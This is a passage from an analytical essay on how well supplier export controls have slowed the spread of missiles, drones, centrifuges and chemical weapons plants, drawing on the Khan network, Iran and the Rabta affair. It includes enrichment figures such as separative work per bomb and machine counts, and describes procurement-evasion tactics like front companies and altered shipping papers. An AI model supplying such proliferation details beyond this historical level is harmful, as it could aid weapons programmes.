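To support Bowen's claim, we would want India's plans from the mid-1980s, with target dates for each version of the Agni, and evidence from engineers about which refused parts delayed the work. Delay alone would not support the claim, since large rocket projects often run late without an embargo.

### How much of the delay came from denial

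Bowen concludes that the regime slowed missile proliferation "dramatically" by making it economically and politically harder. Sidhu, in Arms Control Today, calls the regime's achievements "minimal at best and dubious at worst". The verdicts differ partly because Bowen is judging the pace of missile programmes, while Sidhu is judging the larger aim of limiting nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by restricting the missiles that carry them. Sidhu notes, for example, that Egypt and Syria gave up some missile ambitions while staying outside the chemical and biological conventions.

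On missiles themselves, Sidhu accepts that the embargo contributed in the strongest cases, but he thinks domestic politics and better regional security mattered at least as much in Argentina, Brazil, Libya and South Africa. The details of Condor and South Africa's rocket support his view, while Brazil's technical standstill is better evidence for Bowen's.

They disagree more directly about the countries that continued their missile programmes. Sidhu writes that the regime did not significantly slow India, Iran, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan, and may have revived domestic support for their programmes. Bowen also lists these five among the countries that denial failed to stop. But a programme can succeed despite delays, so the fact that these programmes continued does not show whether the regime delayed them.

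Sidhu's evidence for a backlash is mixed. Indian officials justified the missile programme partly by the need to develop critical components at home because of foreign embargoes, which suggests that denial gave the programme's supporters an argument. Sidhu also points to the missile tests that followed the regime's announcement in 1987, including India's in 1988 and 1989. India must have been developing those missiles well before the announcement, so the regime might have influenced when India tested them but can hardly have caused India to build them.

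Karp offers a different explanation for the programmes that ended. He counts roughly a dozen countries that were considering intercontinental missiles in the late 1980s, and only four in 2012. He credits the fall to the regime, the end of the Cold War and the decline of wars between states. He thinks countries such as Argentina, Brazil and South Africa gave up their programmes because respectable governments were increasingly expected not to build such missiles, and because meeting that expectation brought trade and security cooperation, not because the programmes had become technically impossible.

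If Karp is right, the regime did more than delay missile programmes by denying them technology. But refusals and rewards were connected. The United States could offer Brazil access to space technology because members had been withholding it, and could offer Russia a place in the launch market because Russia was outside that market. Denial may have mattered as much for giving Washington something to trade as for delaying engineers by months.

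The political scientist Dinshaw Mistry is more doubtful about lasting effects. In *Beyond the MTCR* (2003), he argues that the regime may temporarily weaken a state's determination to build ballistic missiles but cannot prevent their eventual development. He and Graham later wrote that it could still delay advanced missiles, though a determined state would get them in time. The four programmes fit this view well. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa wanted trade, loans or technology from the West, and their governments were already reconsidering military ambitions. India was more determined and had a longer technical head start. North Korea, a supplier with little to lose, was harder still to influence and kept selling Scuds despite sanctions.

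Nobody can therefore show that refused exports alone affected missile programmes "dramatically". The word is more defensible for the combination of denial, sanctions, finance and bargaining, at least where a government had reasons to cooperate. Calling the effect on missile programmes "minimal" would understate what happened to Condor and to Brazil's military rockets.

### The missile treaty that nobody negotiated

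The usual case for a stopgap assumes that someone will use the time it gains to negotiate a treaty. Canada proposed a treaty banning ballistic missiles with ranges between 300 and 5,500 kilometres, and American arms control officials studied a similar idea. In 1995, however, the regime's members reportedly reached a consensus against such a global treaty. Bowen thinks it would have needed the nuclear powers' support and probably would not have got it. Most of China's ballistic missiles were land-based and fell within the proposed limits. If China refused to join, India would also refuse, and then Pakistan.

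Members instead promoted a voluntary code, which governments adopted in 2002 as the Hague Code of Conduct. Signatories agree to exercise restraint, declare their missile policies and give notice of launches, but the code does not ban any missiles. Ninety-three states signed at first, and 134 had signed by 2012. China, India, Iran, North Korea, Pakistan and Syria were not among the original signatories.

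Graham and Mistry argued in 2006 that two treaties were still possible, a ban on intermediate-range missiles and a ban on flight tests of new missiles. Satellites could help verify a test ban by detecting the heat of a launch, and the ban could hinder development because first tests of multi-stage missiles have almost always failed. France, Israel and India tested missiles five to twelve times before declaring them operational, although North Korea deployed its simpler Nodong after a single test. Graham and Mistry also proposed cheap satellite launches for countries that gave up space rockets, a more generous answer to the problem that had held up the original talks for 18 months.

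### Drones and an old threshold

The regime has always covered unmanned aircraft, and the first version of Category I listed large target and reconnaissance drones. This caused little trouble while few countries wanted to buy large drones. But a modern surveillance or attack drone may exceed the range limit because it is built to fly for many hours. A government that wanted such a drone for border patrols then faced the same strong presumption of refusal as a buyer of a ballistic missile.

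In July 2020 the Trump administration announced that it would treat large drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres an hour as though they belonged to Category II, so that officials could judge each sale on its merits. In September 2025 the second Trump administration went further by deciding to review exports of large drones much as it reviews those of crewed fighter aircraft. The official who announced the regime in 1987 had said that nobody could feasibly control the aircraft trade in the same way, and the United States now groups large drones with aircraft.

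Supporters of the 2020 change said it applied the rules responsibly. New Paradigms Forum's *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* defends it, while crediting the regime with making its members much more restrained than they would otherwise have been. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* welcomes the revision but finds it insufficient, because missiles and drones have become widely available weapons of choice. Hudson Institute's *Modernizing the Missile Technology Control Regime* argues that including drones at all was a mistake, which no adjustment of speed, range or payload can fix. It cites a finding that foreign-made drones, mostly Chinese, are a growing threat to American and allied troops. If a buyer can get a comparable drone from China, which is not a member, the United States may lose the sale by refusing, without delaying the buyer.

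The threshold has also become too high to catch some dangerous weapons. It was designed to identify anything that could carry a crude nuclear bomb a certain distance, so a small attack drone or a cruise missile with a light conventional warhead can stay below it and still do great damage. Bowen cites a 1990s estimate that more than 70 countries together had over 75,000 anti-ship cruise missiles. Their owners could have adapted many of these to hit targets on land by adding satellite navigation. Some analysts suggested controlling the few technologies that advanced cruise missiles needed, such as stealth and high-performance engines, which almost no country outside the regime made at the time.

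A new common threshold would need every member's consent, but each government can reinterpret the guidelines for its own sales, so the United States could act alone in 2020 and 2025. Other suppliers can do the same, as France and Russia did when they argued that their rocket engines were for peaceful space programmes.

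## Suppliers outside the groups and home production

Members of the missile regime can loosen its rules by reinterpreting them, and buyers can avoid the rules by buying the same goods from suppliers outside it. How much a supplier group can withhold depends on its coverage (the share of an item's sources that its members control) and on how long they keep that share.

A supplier group may fail to stop a buyer even if its members make nearly all of an item, because the buyer needs only one other source. A major maker may never have joined the group, a former customer may have started selling, or the buyer may learn to make the item itself. Denial delays the buyer only until the first of these sources is available. If a country would need ten years to build a rocket engine but a non-member will sell it one next year, the group has delayed it by about a year, and hindering home production will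 not lengthen the delay.

### Chinese missiles for Saudi Arabia

China's sale of DF-3 missiles to Saudi Arabia became public in March 1988, eleven months after the missile regime's announcement. Bowen gives their range as 2,700 kilometres, nine times the regime's threshold and about three times the range planned for Condor II. The regime's members could hinder Condor by refusing to sell parts, but they could not stop China, which had made no commitments to them, from selling complete missiles.

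China had also developed the M-9, with a range of 600 kilometres, for export. The Soviet Union dominated the trade in complete missiles in the 1970s and 1980s, selling Frog and SS-21 missiles as well as Scuds. The regime's seven members therefore controlled many of the sources of components and know-how in 1987, but few of the sources of finished missiles.

The United States officially explained that it had left out Moscow because talks among close allies would be simpler and others could join later. Bowen thinks it more likely that Washington expected the Soviet Union to be uninterested or hostile, since its missile exports brought in money and political influence. The Reagan administration began separate talks with both countries in 1988, but they achieved little because both countries were still profiting from the trade.

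Admitting an outside supplier improves a regime's coverage but can weaken its rules. Sidhu writes in Arms Control Today that Russia attached conditions when it joined the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1995. It wanted export disputes settled multilaterally, more opportunities to sell controlled items to members, and a say in the regime's rules. Ukraine reserved the right to produce missiles when it joined in 1998, although the United States had wanted new members to give up any above the regime's threshold. Sidhu believes that enlargement lowered the entry standards and made consensus harder to reach. China promised in 1992 to follow the guidelines but refused to accept the stricter 1993 version, and members have been reluctant to admit it.

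### Customers that became suppliers

In *Proliferation Rings*, Braun and Chyba (2004) describe networks of developing countries that trade weapons technology among themselves. They feared that each country would supply what another lacked until none needed Western firms, which would make export controls "moot".

Their main example is an exchange between Pakistan and North Korea. North Korea had learnt to copy the Soviet Scud and developed a larger missile, the Nodong. Pakistan could enrich uranium, partly thanks to its purchases in the 1970s. According to unnamed Pakistani, South Korean and American officials, the relationship began as early as 1993 with plans for the Nodong. Pakistan tested its own version, the Ghauri-1, in April 1998. That year, A. Q. Khan's laboratory reportedly began sending North Korea blueprints and components for centrifuges.

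Barter suited both Pakistan and North Korea. Pakistan was short of hard currency, and North Korea wanted a new source of bomb material because a 1994 agreement with the United States had frozen its plutonium production. Neither country needed a licence from any supplier group member for what it gave the other.

North Korea had other missile customers. Braun and Chyba include Iran and Libya, and the Wisconsin Project, an American group that tracks weapons-related trade, also names Egypt and Syria in its *Testimony* to Congress. The testimony opposed a bill that would have let American firms sell a controlled item if the buyer could get enough of it elsewhere at a reasonable price. It argued that even rocket engines might qualify, because North Korea was selling them. The objection has some force, because if the foreign engine is less reliable, refusing to sell a better one still puts the buyer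 at a disadvantage.

Khan also ran a private business. His associate B. S. A. Tahir admitted selling Iran two containers of surplus Pakistani centrifuge equipment in 1994 and 1995 for $3 million. Khan's network offered Libya a complete enrichment plant and apparently sold it a workable bomb design. Braun and Chyba cite an estimate that the Libyan business alone earned about $100 million. A Malaysian company, Scomi Precision Engineering, made centrifuge components, and the network sent them through Dubai to hide their destination.

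In October 2003, at Taranto in Italy, Western governments intercepted the BBC China, a German-owned ship carrying parts for several thousand centrifuges to Libya. They missed some motors and frequency converters that a Turkish firm had reportedly bought for the network, and these were found only when the ship reached Tripoli in March 2004. Montgomery writes in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that American and British intelligence had known about the Libyan shipments by 2000 and had tracked the intercepted parts from the factory.

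Braun and Chyba's evidence also shows that the network was far from independent of Western suppliers. The network relied on European engineers who had worked with Urenco, the enrichment company from which Khan took his first designs. North Korea wanted parts for about 4,000 centrifuges, and its agents went to a German company for aluminium tubes made in Britain. The freight papers listed a Chinese aircraft manufacturer as the destination, but authorities tracked the shipment and stopped it in Egypt.

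The interception did not end the programme. Montgomery reports that North Korea was making centrifuge parts at home, probably by 2009. The interception may account for part of the delay, but North Korea also had to learn to make and run the centrifuges. Home production mattered more than Khan's sales for the country's first nuclear test, in 2006, which used plutonium. Braun and Chyba write that North Korea's reactors were thought to follow a British design of the 1950s, which it built from published technical literature.

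### How hard it is to build a basic centrifuge

In 1960, according to the National Security Archive, the US secretary of state and the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission led an effort with West European allies to place new gas centrifuge research under secrecy and export controls. A State Department adviser warned that if scientists developed the process in the open, a number of countries could use it, perhaps secretly.

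The basic centrifuge design was already spreading in the 1960s. In July 1960 Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer, completed an unclassified report at the University of Virginia on a short, simple centrifuge. By 1965 the university had no spare copies to send to people who requested one. The head of Iraq's centrifuge programme later said he got his copy from an Italian on the original distribution list.

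Kemp (2014) argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that nearly every state can now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or materials that exporters could control. Kemp, an MIT engineer and former State Department adviser, examined 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the technological barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. Ordinary industry had caught up with the tools needed to make centrifuges, though the machines themselves had not become simpler.

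Kemp's argument applies only to simple subcritical centrifuges, whose rotors spin below the critical speeds at which they would vibrate violently. The longer the rotor, the lower these speeds are, so subcritical machines use short rotors. This makes them easier to build but limits how much uranium they can enrich. A longer, supercritical centrifuge can enrich more uranium, but its rotor has to pass through a critical speed without breaking, so its makers may join several tubes with flexible bellows and must balance them carefully. Kemp accepts that controls can still limit the spread of better centrifuges.

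Summaries of his study give slightly different counts, and may be counting slightly different things. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with "only a minimum of technical and human resources". Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, says that 13 of the 20 states that built enrichment facilities did so without outside help. By either count, well over half of the programmes succeeded with few resources or without foreign help.

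The teams could be very small. Australia's programme began with two people and had three to six researchers in its first three years. According to Montgomery, Kemp puts the average development time for home-grown subcritical designs at two years.

In the blog post *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), Kemp describes a plant that could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. It would need a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians, fit in a school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator. In 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million. By comparison, the wartime enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, which used a different process, employed about 12,000 people at its peak.

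### Objections to Kemp's argument

Many of the countries in Kemp's study, such as Italy and Sweden, had strong industries and universities. Countries that start a centrifuge programme are not a random sample, so their success does not show that a much poorer country would do as well, though Kemp suggests that many or most developing countries now have what the simplest programmes needed. He names Libya, and possibly Iraq, as exceptions that failed because their institutions could not run a research programme, and he says controls can make such weaknesses worse.

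Building a plant also takes much more than a working prototype. Brazil's programme started with perhaps ten to twenty people but grew to between 100 and 150, and José Goldemberg, formerly Brazil's science secretary, put its development cost at about $250 million by 2005. Brazil spent that money over many years and on better machines, so the figure does not refute Kemp's estimate of $20 million, but it suggests that his estimate is closer to a minimum than to what a government should expect to pay.

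The Federation of American Scientists' *Centrifuges and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation* disagrees more directly, saying that making centrifuges requires materials, parts and precision machine tools unusual enough for governments to monitor the trade in them. This fits the programmes that Khan supplied, whose orders for tubes and motors investigators could trace. It applies less well to a government that accepts a crude design to avoid unusual orders. We cannot know how many of the unaided programmes modern controls would have caught without a list of the materials and tools each one imported.

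Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency, mostly agrees with Kemp but thinks politics already provides much of the protection that technology no longer provides. He counts nine states known or suspected of secret nuclear activities after joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and says that all but Iraq and Syria chose or were persuaded to stop well short of a weapon. On this view, the lasting restraint comes from the treaty and the interests behind it, and supplier controls add some time. Most of the countries Kemp considers capable of building a bomb have not tried, which supports Jenkins's view.

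### What a buyer gives up by making its own

A government that builds what it cannot buy may get a worse product, fewer units, or the same product years later. We can estimate the loss of quality for centrifuges. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU). Braun and Chyba use about 200 SWU for each kilogram of highly enriched uranium. They cite a Chinese warhead design, passed to Pakistan, that used about 15 kilograms, so one such bomb requires about 3,000 SWU.

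| Centrifuge | Output per machine (SWU a year) | Machines needed for one bomb a year |
|---|---|---|
| Zippe's design of 1960 | 0.43 | about 7,000 |
| Pakistan's P-1, with aluminium rotors | 2–3 | 1,000–1,500 |
| Pakistan's P-2, with a rotor of maraging steel | 4–6 | 500–750 |

The table assumes that every machine works all year. A cruder bomb like the one dropped on Hiroshima needs about 60 kilograms, which would multiply the last column by four. If controls keep a country from obtaining maraging steel, an especially strong alloy, and it falls back on the P-1, it needs twice as many machines for the same output. With Zippe's original design it would need roughly ten times as many as with the P-2, and would have to make and maintain all of them. Later subcritical designs did better than Zippe's, so this is close to the worst case.

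None of these losses rules out a bomb, but they may matter to a government that wants a large arsenal quickly or needs to hide its plant. Montgomery notes that a building full of centrifuges gives off heat, which probably helped outsiders find a secret North Korean enrichment site at Kangson. A government that needs thousands of extra machines is also more likely to make a purchase that exposes its program, though a small plant could still be very hard to find.

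### Iran's centrifuges, missiles and drones

Iran reportedly had 500 working P-1 centrifuges by 1995, assembled from Khan's shipments, other imports and parts made in Iran. On the figures above, these could have produced enough uranium for one bomb in two to three years. Yet Iran did not put uranium gas into the first centrifuge at its Natanz pilot plant until June 2003, and it started a group of ten machines that August. Iran evidently had the machines before it was able to run an enrichment plant, although political decisions and the need for secrecy may also have slowed the work.

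By 2003 Iran was making some of the equipment itself. Its military later acknowledged producing P-1-type centrifuges at an air base near Tehran. But Iranian representatives were also asking European middlemen about tens of thousands of magnets for the better P-2. The imported equipment also helped expose the programme. Inspectors found traces of highly enriched uranium at two sites. Iran denied one violation by explaining that the traces had arrived on equipment bought abroad, which meant admitting that it had received foreign help.

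Iran knew that its first centrifuge was poorly designed, but Montgomery writes that it could not test a machine based on a new design until 2009, some 15 years after the first of Khan's two containers. According to Jenkins, Iran had 19,000 centrifuges by 2014. Denial, sabotage and Iran's own difficulties had slowed the programme and made it less efficient, but had not prevented large-scale production.

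Iran also had reason to make missiles because Iraq had hit its cities with Scuds during their war in the 1980s. Sidhu writes that Iran came to see missiles as a substitute for combat aircraft, for which it had no reliable supplier. North Korean help let it begin without the regime's members. Iran later produced many missiles of several types itself, so the regime's early control over Western components did not last.

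Iran could design and assemble its own drones, but it still relied on foreign chips. Investigators who took apart Iranian-designed Shahed drones that Russia had fired at Ukraine found many foreign electronic parts, including ordinary commercial chips from American and European companies. This dependence is hard for a supplier group to exploit, because even if its members host most of the factories, they have less control over resale. Each drone needs only a few cheap parts that distributors sell all over the world, and a mark on a chip identifies its maker but not the dealer who sold it to Iran.

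Montgomery mentions wreckage as another source that no licence covers. Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone and reportedly rebuilt it. A wreck can reveal shapes and materials, but it does not show engineers how to make the engine or sensors. Iran also became a second-tier supplier by supplying Russia.

### Whether denial speeds up home production

Refusing a sale can encourage a government to spend more on making the item at home, but it also denies that government machines, materials and teachers that would have helped. Critics of export controls tend to stress the first effect and defenders the second. Which effect is larger probably varies by case.

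Some of the evidence for a backlash shows countries switching to other weapons rather than making faster progress. According to Sidhu, Taiwan and South Korea gave up ballistic missile programmes, but both then developed capable cruise missiles at home. Iran similarly turned to missiles when it could not buy aircraft. A supplier group that measures its success by the weapon it controls may miss the weapons that replace it.

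The experience of Khan's customers suggests that easy access to foreign designs can slow home production. Pakistan had been working on a simple subcritical centrifuge and dropped it for Khan's more difficult Urenco design. Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that the final version took six years, three times the average for simple home-grown machines. Khan's plans were incomplete and inaccurate, and Urenco had abandoned the design before he took it. Libya and Iran then inherited the same problems. Montgomery concludes that the spread of centrifuges slowed proliferation and was, on balance, a success for those trying to prevent it.

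That conclusion is plausible for Pakistan but too strong as a general claim. The two-year average comes from subcritical designs, while Pakistan was building a more productive machine. The average is also a poor guide to Libya, whose institutions might not have been able to build a simple centrifuge on their own. Without Khan, Libya might well have had no programme worth slowing. North Korea later made its own centrifuges based on Khan's designs.

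A fair test would compare similar countries that could and could not buy the technology freely. For centrifuges there is hardly any such comparison, because the countries that had good ones seldom sold them openly. Denial seems to make governments more willing to start producing at home, but it makes the work harder once they have started. It would speed up the finished weapon only if the extra effort outweighed the lost help, and none of these cases clearly shows that.

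Montgomery raises the related question of whether selling can sometimes restrain a buyer more than refusing. A country that depends on imports may invest less in its own industry, and its supplier can monitor it and perhaps cut it off later. Knowledge of Khan's common design also helped foreign governments sabotage Iran's enrichment, including with the Stuxnet computer virus. But this strategy works only if the supplier can monitor the buyer and the buyer does not learn too much from the goods. Selling complete missiles or a working enrichment plant would be very risky.

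### Where denial still buys years

Denying exports works best when few countries make the item and all of them belong to the group or are willing to follow its rules. This has to be true of every form in which the buyer could use the item. In 1987 relatively few countries could supply advanced rocket components, but Saudi Arabia could buy a finished rocket from China. The number of producers is also unlikely to stay low if the item is profitable and other countries can learn to make it.

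Suppliers have a more durable advantage in tacit knowledge, which engineers gain by practice and cannot fully write down, such as why a designer chose a certain tolerance. Khan's blueprints did not contain it, and he said that the Iranians and Libyans "didn't have the required infrastructure, the trained manpower or technical know-how". A supplier group can therefore gain time by restricting training and the movement of experts, as well as equipment. The Khan network also shows the limit of such restrictions, because a few experienced engineers can take much of their knowledge into private consulting.

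Controls also work better when a part needs expensive or unusual tooling, since a small country may be unable to justify building an entire industry for a few hundred parts. Additive manufacturing, or 3D printing, could weaken this condition. It lets a country send a part's design abroad as a digital file, and some analysts expect it to make weapons components much easier to produce. Montgomery is sceptical, because large parts are difficult to print, the process is slow and still needs manual work, and engineers know less about how printed parts behave than about machined ones. Centrifuge makers would also need special metal powders, some of which governments already control. If printing did spread, suppliers might have to watch for orders of maraging steel powder instead of aluminium tubes.

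Controls on any fixed design become less effective over time. Kemp points out that the technology needed for a nuclear weapon has stayed much the same while countries' industries have improved. Suppliers can keep their lead by controlling each new generation of a product, but this prevents a weapon only if the weapon needs the latest generation, and a buyer refused the best centrifuges can still make a bomb with much worse ones.

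## West German exports, the Rabta plant and failures of enforcement

A supplier group can restrict only what its members control at home. West Germany belonged to the Australia Group from the start, and by the group's first meeting in 1985 it required licences for several precursors and for chemical plants. Over the next few years, West German companies nevertheless designed and helped equip a chemical weapons factory at Rabta, in Libya. Prosecutors opened a criminal investigation only in January 1989, after the New York Times had reported the story on its front page.

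### Pesticide equipment for Iraq

Sales to Iraq had been an earlier warning. Karl Kolb, a laboratory supplier near Frankfurt, and its affiliate Pilot Plant sold chemical equipment there for years. In late February 1984 the West German government ordered an audit of both firms. The auditors found that since 1975 the firms had delivered seven glass laboratory plants and two plants for making pesticide ingredients to a complex near Samarra. The buyer was Iraq's state pesticide enterprise. The findings appear in *Herstellung chemischer Waffen im Ausland mit chemischen Anlagen deutscher Firmen* (1984), the federal government's answer to questions from the Green party.

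At the time, exporters needed a licence only for equipment "specially constructed" to make chemical weapon agents. Kolb sold its plants from a catalogue, so the government concluded that the plants had needed no licence and that officials had had no reason to check what the plants could make. It also told parliament that the plants could not make nerve gas without elaborate extra equipment, and that it had no evidence that anyone had supplied this equipment.

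On 9 August 1984, the government began requiring a licence for any chemical plant or part that was "suitable" for making mustard gas, other highly toxic compounds or organophosphorus compounds, a family that includes both pesticides and nerve agents (Bundesregierung, 1989). Officials no longer had to show that the equipment was designed for that purpose. According to the White House (1991), the Germans aimed the rule especially at Kolb's exports to Samarra, but Kolb still won a court case against the blocking of its shipments.

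Once the equipment was in Iraq, the West German government could inspect it only with Iraq's permission. A parliamentary question that the Bundesregierung (1984) answered in September cited a news agency report from July that the government was seeking permission to inspect the plants.

Six years later, an expert working for prosecutors in Darmstadt contradicted the government's original assessment. The Bundesregierung's *Militärische Belieferung des Irak* (1990) acknowledged his finding that the Iraqi plant to which Kolb and other German firms had contributed was specially constructed to make poison gas. If he was right, the plant as a whole met even the narrow test that applied before August 1984, although some individual deliveries may have looked ordinary. The weak law was therefore only part of the problem, because the auditors had also relied on the firms' own papers to determine what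 the equipment was for. In March 1991 the prosecutors charged twelve people and one company, Preussag, over the Samarra complex.

### A pharmaceutical plant for Hong Kong

In November 1984, three months after the rule changed, the chemical company Imhausen-Chemie signed a contract with the Hong Kong firm Pen Tsao to supply the designs, technical data and processes for a plant to make fine chemicals and pharmaceutical ingredients. The price was 32.4 million marks. West German intelligence later reported that the two firms were interlinked, so Imhausen was in effect selling to an associate.

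The plant was really for Rabta, where its builders called it Pharma 150. A third firm, IBI, owned by the businessman Ihsan Barbouti, handled the money and used an office in Frankfurt to buy even the small parts. GfA, an Imhausen subsidiary, was responsible for the control system. According to the intelligence service, a Belgian company shipped components nominally bound for Hong Kong, and somebody changed the cargo's papers at sea. Customs investigators could not confirm the change of papers, but they found a telex about a shipment from Hong Kong to Libya of thiodiglycol, the mustard gas ingredient that West Germany had made subject to export licensing in May 1984.

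Salzgitter, an industrial group owned by the West German state, supplied plans for the plant. Senator Jesse Helms, a harsh critic of the West German government, claimed in *Warnings of West German Involvement in Libya's Poison Gas Complex* (1989) that Salzgitter had assigned 45 engineers to the design and that this was an open secret. The chronology he submitted with his speech does not include that number. It is also not clear from the number how many of the engineers knew where the plant was going, although by 1985 some of the specialists involved had begun to doubt that it was a pharmaceutical project for Hong Kong.

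### What officials knew

The Bundesregierung published an unusually detailed account of what it had learnt about Rabta, including secret intelligence reports. The table gives the main steps.

| Date | What officials learnt | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| April 1980 | The intelligence service (BND) hears that East and West German experts are helping Libya develop a chemical weapons plant | The BND rules out deliberate involvement by German firms |
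| July 1985 | The embassy in Moscow reports a tip about Imhausen, a Hong Kong contract, a state-owned German partner and Libya | The licensing office finds no application from Imhausen |
| June–August 1987 | An allied service reports a nearly finished plant at Rabta, and the BND supports this with satellite pictures | The account records no inquiry into suppliers |
| March 1988 | Customs investigators hear that IBI may be involved in illegal technology transfer | They close the file that month |
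| May 1988 | The US embassy names Imhausen as a supplier | The finance ministry audits another firm named in the note, but not Imhausen |
| July 1988 | An allied service names Imhausen, IBI and Pen Tsao | Customs begins covert inquiries in August |
| November 1988 | The US secretary of state and the director of the CIA brief Chancellor Kohl | Covert inquiries continue |

The tip of July 1985 contained most of the facts of the case. Helms's chronology dates it to 1984, before Imhausen had signed the contract. The embassy's source said that the customer wanted glass pipes instead of steel ones, and took this as a sign that the plant would make poison gas. The BND replied that glass pipes proved nothing and that many German companies could build such a plant. It was probably right about the pipes, but someone could have checked the tip's other details, including the firm it named, the Hong Kong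 contract and the state-owned partner.

The government defended itself by saying that its information was too vague for a targeted investigation until July 1988. Much of the intelligence was poor. For five years the BND believed that Libya had a mustard gas plant at Abu Kammash, and it withdrew that judgement only in October 1988. It also suspected a site at Tajura. In January 1988 it thought that no West German firm had helped build Rabta. When the Australia Group met that April, delegates named Japanese suppliers but no German ones. Sharing information through the group did not help if members had not identified their own firms.

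This defence is much weaker for Imhausen itself. *Chemical Weapons Proliferation* (Zanders, 1990), a Belgian researcher's study of the affair, notes that customs officers could audit a company's foreign trade without suspecting it of an offence. They could therefore have visited Imhausen in 1985 or in May 1988. An audit might not have found anything illegal, but it would probably have turned up a 32.4 million mark contract with a little-known Hong Kong firm.

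### Exposure and trials

Kohl first received a summary of the intelligence on Rabta on 20 October 1988. His foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, was not told about the American note of May 1988 until 16 January 1989. Customs investigators spent December pursuing an informant who missed one meeting and later gave them boxes of papers. The papers linked Imhausen and IBI to Pharma 150, but the investigators found no sign of an unlicensed export.

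On 29 December the finance ministry ordered an open audit of Imhausen because it expected press reports that would make covert work useless. The New York Times story appeared on 1 January. Four days later, the auditors finished the first part of the audit without finding any illegal exports to Libya. Prosecutors in Offenburg opened a formal investigation on 13 January. By 18 January the auditors had found the Hong Kong contract, but they concluded that Imhausen had needed no licence to export the know-how. In its February report, the government accepted that the plant's builders had meant it for chemical weapons from the beginning.

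After his arrest in May 1989, Imhausen's head, Jürgen Hippenstiel-Imhausen, denied any involvement. In June 1990 he pleaded guilty to breaking the export law and evading taxes, but still maintained that the plant was for medicines. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency gives his sentence as five years, but the Los Angeles Times' *Bonn Moves to Stem Illegal Exports* says he received three, the maximum at the time. Both may be partly right, since three years was the limit for the export offence and the five-year term may include the tax offence.

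The Jewish Telegraphic Agency also reported on a later trial in Mannheim of three other Imhausen executives. One of them, Eugen Lang, had claimed to know nothing about poison gas until the American press reports. He then admitted he had known the plant's real purpose since 1986, and produced a cheque for 225,000 marks that he called his bonus from the project. His co-defendant Rüdiger Berndt still said he had believed he was working on a pharmaceutical plant for Hong Kong.

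Prosecutors read the existing law more broadly than the government had. In February 1989 the government said that Imhausen could legally have sent an electronic controller to Libya without a licence. But according to an answer that the Bundestag, the federal parliament, published in March 1990, prosecutors thought that sending such a controller might have broken the 1984 rule on chemical plants. As with Kolb, officials had concluded too quickly that the law did not apply.

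### Why the controls failed

West German manufacturers decided for themselves whether a product needed a licence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *German Curbs Unlikely to Halt Toxic Weapons*. The licensing office therefore knew only about the firms that applied. Ministries asked it about Imhausen in July 1985, June 1988 and October 1988, and each time it reported no applications. The lack of applications did not show whether Imhausen was innocent or avoiding the office. The government had told the office in November 1984 to refer any application to send chemical plants to Libya, but that instruction did not help when the customer on paper was in Hong Kong.

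Official licensing figures also showed almost no trade of the kind that the prosecutors were investigating at Samarra. According to the German federal government, the office approved only about half a million marks' worth of chemical equipment for Iraq from 1985 to 1989.

The office was also badly overworked. According to Zanders, about 80 staff, few with the necessary technical expertise, handled some 80,000 applications a year, or four to five per official every working day. The Los Angeles Times reports 75 employees and 100,000 applications, and says the office approved all but a few dozen. More licensing staff would have done little to stop Imhausen, because it had not applied for a license. Customs auditors and investigators were more likely to catch it.

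Gaps in the law would have limited even a thorough audit. West German firms could export know-how for a chemical weapons plant without a licence, and West German engineers could legally help build one abroad. Imhausen had sold mainly designs and expertise, which were easier to export legally than the equipment.

Responsibility was also divided. The economics ministry oversaw licensing and the finance ministry oversaw customs, while the BND reported to the chancellery. The government's account shows that the BND and customs investigators were working together by August 1988, so the Los Angeles Times goes too far in saying that the finance ministry never received the intelligence reports on Rabta. But the BND had sent most of its earlier reports to other ministries, and it often could not let investigators use its information in court without endangering a source.

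The penalties were too low to deter a large sale. Before July 1990 the maximum prison term under the foreign trade law was three years, and the maximum fine was 500,000 marks, about 1.5 per cent of the price in the Hong Kong contract. Zanders cites the arms trade expert Michael Brzoska, who found that firms caught exporting weapons or technology illegally received only short probation terms. One court accepted that a company's experience had led it to believe the government was not very intent on enforcement.

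That belief had some basis. West Germany exported more than 30 per cent of its gross national product, and its foreign trade law required officials to interfere with business as little as possible. Hans-Jürgen Müller of the exporters' association also pointed out that a buyer could order pipes, valves and compressors from 10, 20 or 30 suppliers, and that a government could not blacklist all of these. This is a serious objection to controlling individual parts, but it is less convincing as an explanation of Rabta, where one company had sold the design of the whole plant.

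### Three years of reform

The West German government proposed tighter controls in February 1989, and the first of them took effect on 1 April. The European Community moved faster. Its members agreed on 14 February that they needed urgent measures, and eight days later the Council of the European Communities' *Council Regulation (EEC) No 428/89* (1989) made export authorisation compulsory for eight precursors in every member state. France, Greece and Denmark had rejected such a regulation almost five years earlier. The new regulation covered thiodiglycol but not equipment or designs, so it would not have restricted most of Imhausen's business.

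West Germany's more ambitious bill then missed the government's deadline of 1 January 1990. Zanders reports that critics blamed delaying tactics by the Christian Democratic parties, which also wanted shorter prison sentences. Parliament raised the maximum term to 10 years in July 1990. That October it introduced terms of up to 15 years for helping to produce nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, including work that Germans did abroad.

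The reform gained momentum from another scandal during the Gulf War, when Germans learnt how much their companies had contributed to Iraq's chemical weapons and longer-range missiles. In February 1991 the cabinet approved ten further measures, two weeks after the economics minister formally proposed them. Parliament passed the final law on 14 February 1992, just over three years after the exposure of Rabta.

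The Bundesregierung (1992) reported the results that March. The table combines its figures with the earlier penalty given by the White House.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing staff | about 70 | 228 (early 1992) |
| Staff of the central customs investigation office | 94 (1988) | about 270 (1992) |
| Company audits a year | 405 (1989) | 1,051 (1991) |
| Maximum prison term | 3 years | 15 years for the gravest cases |

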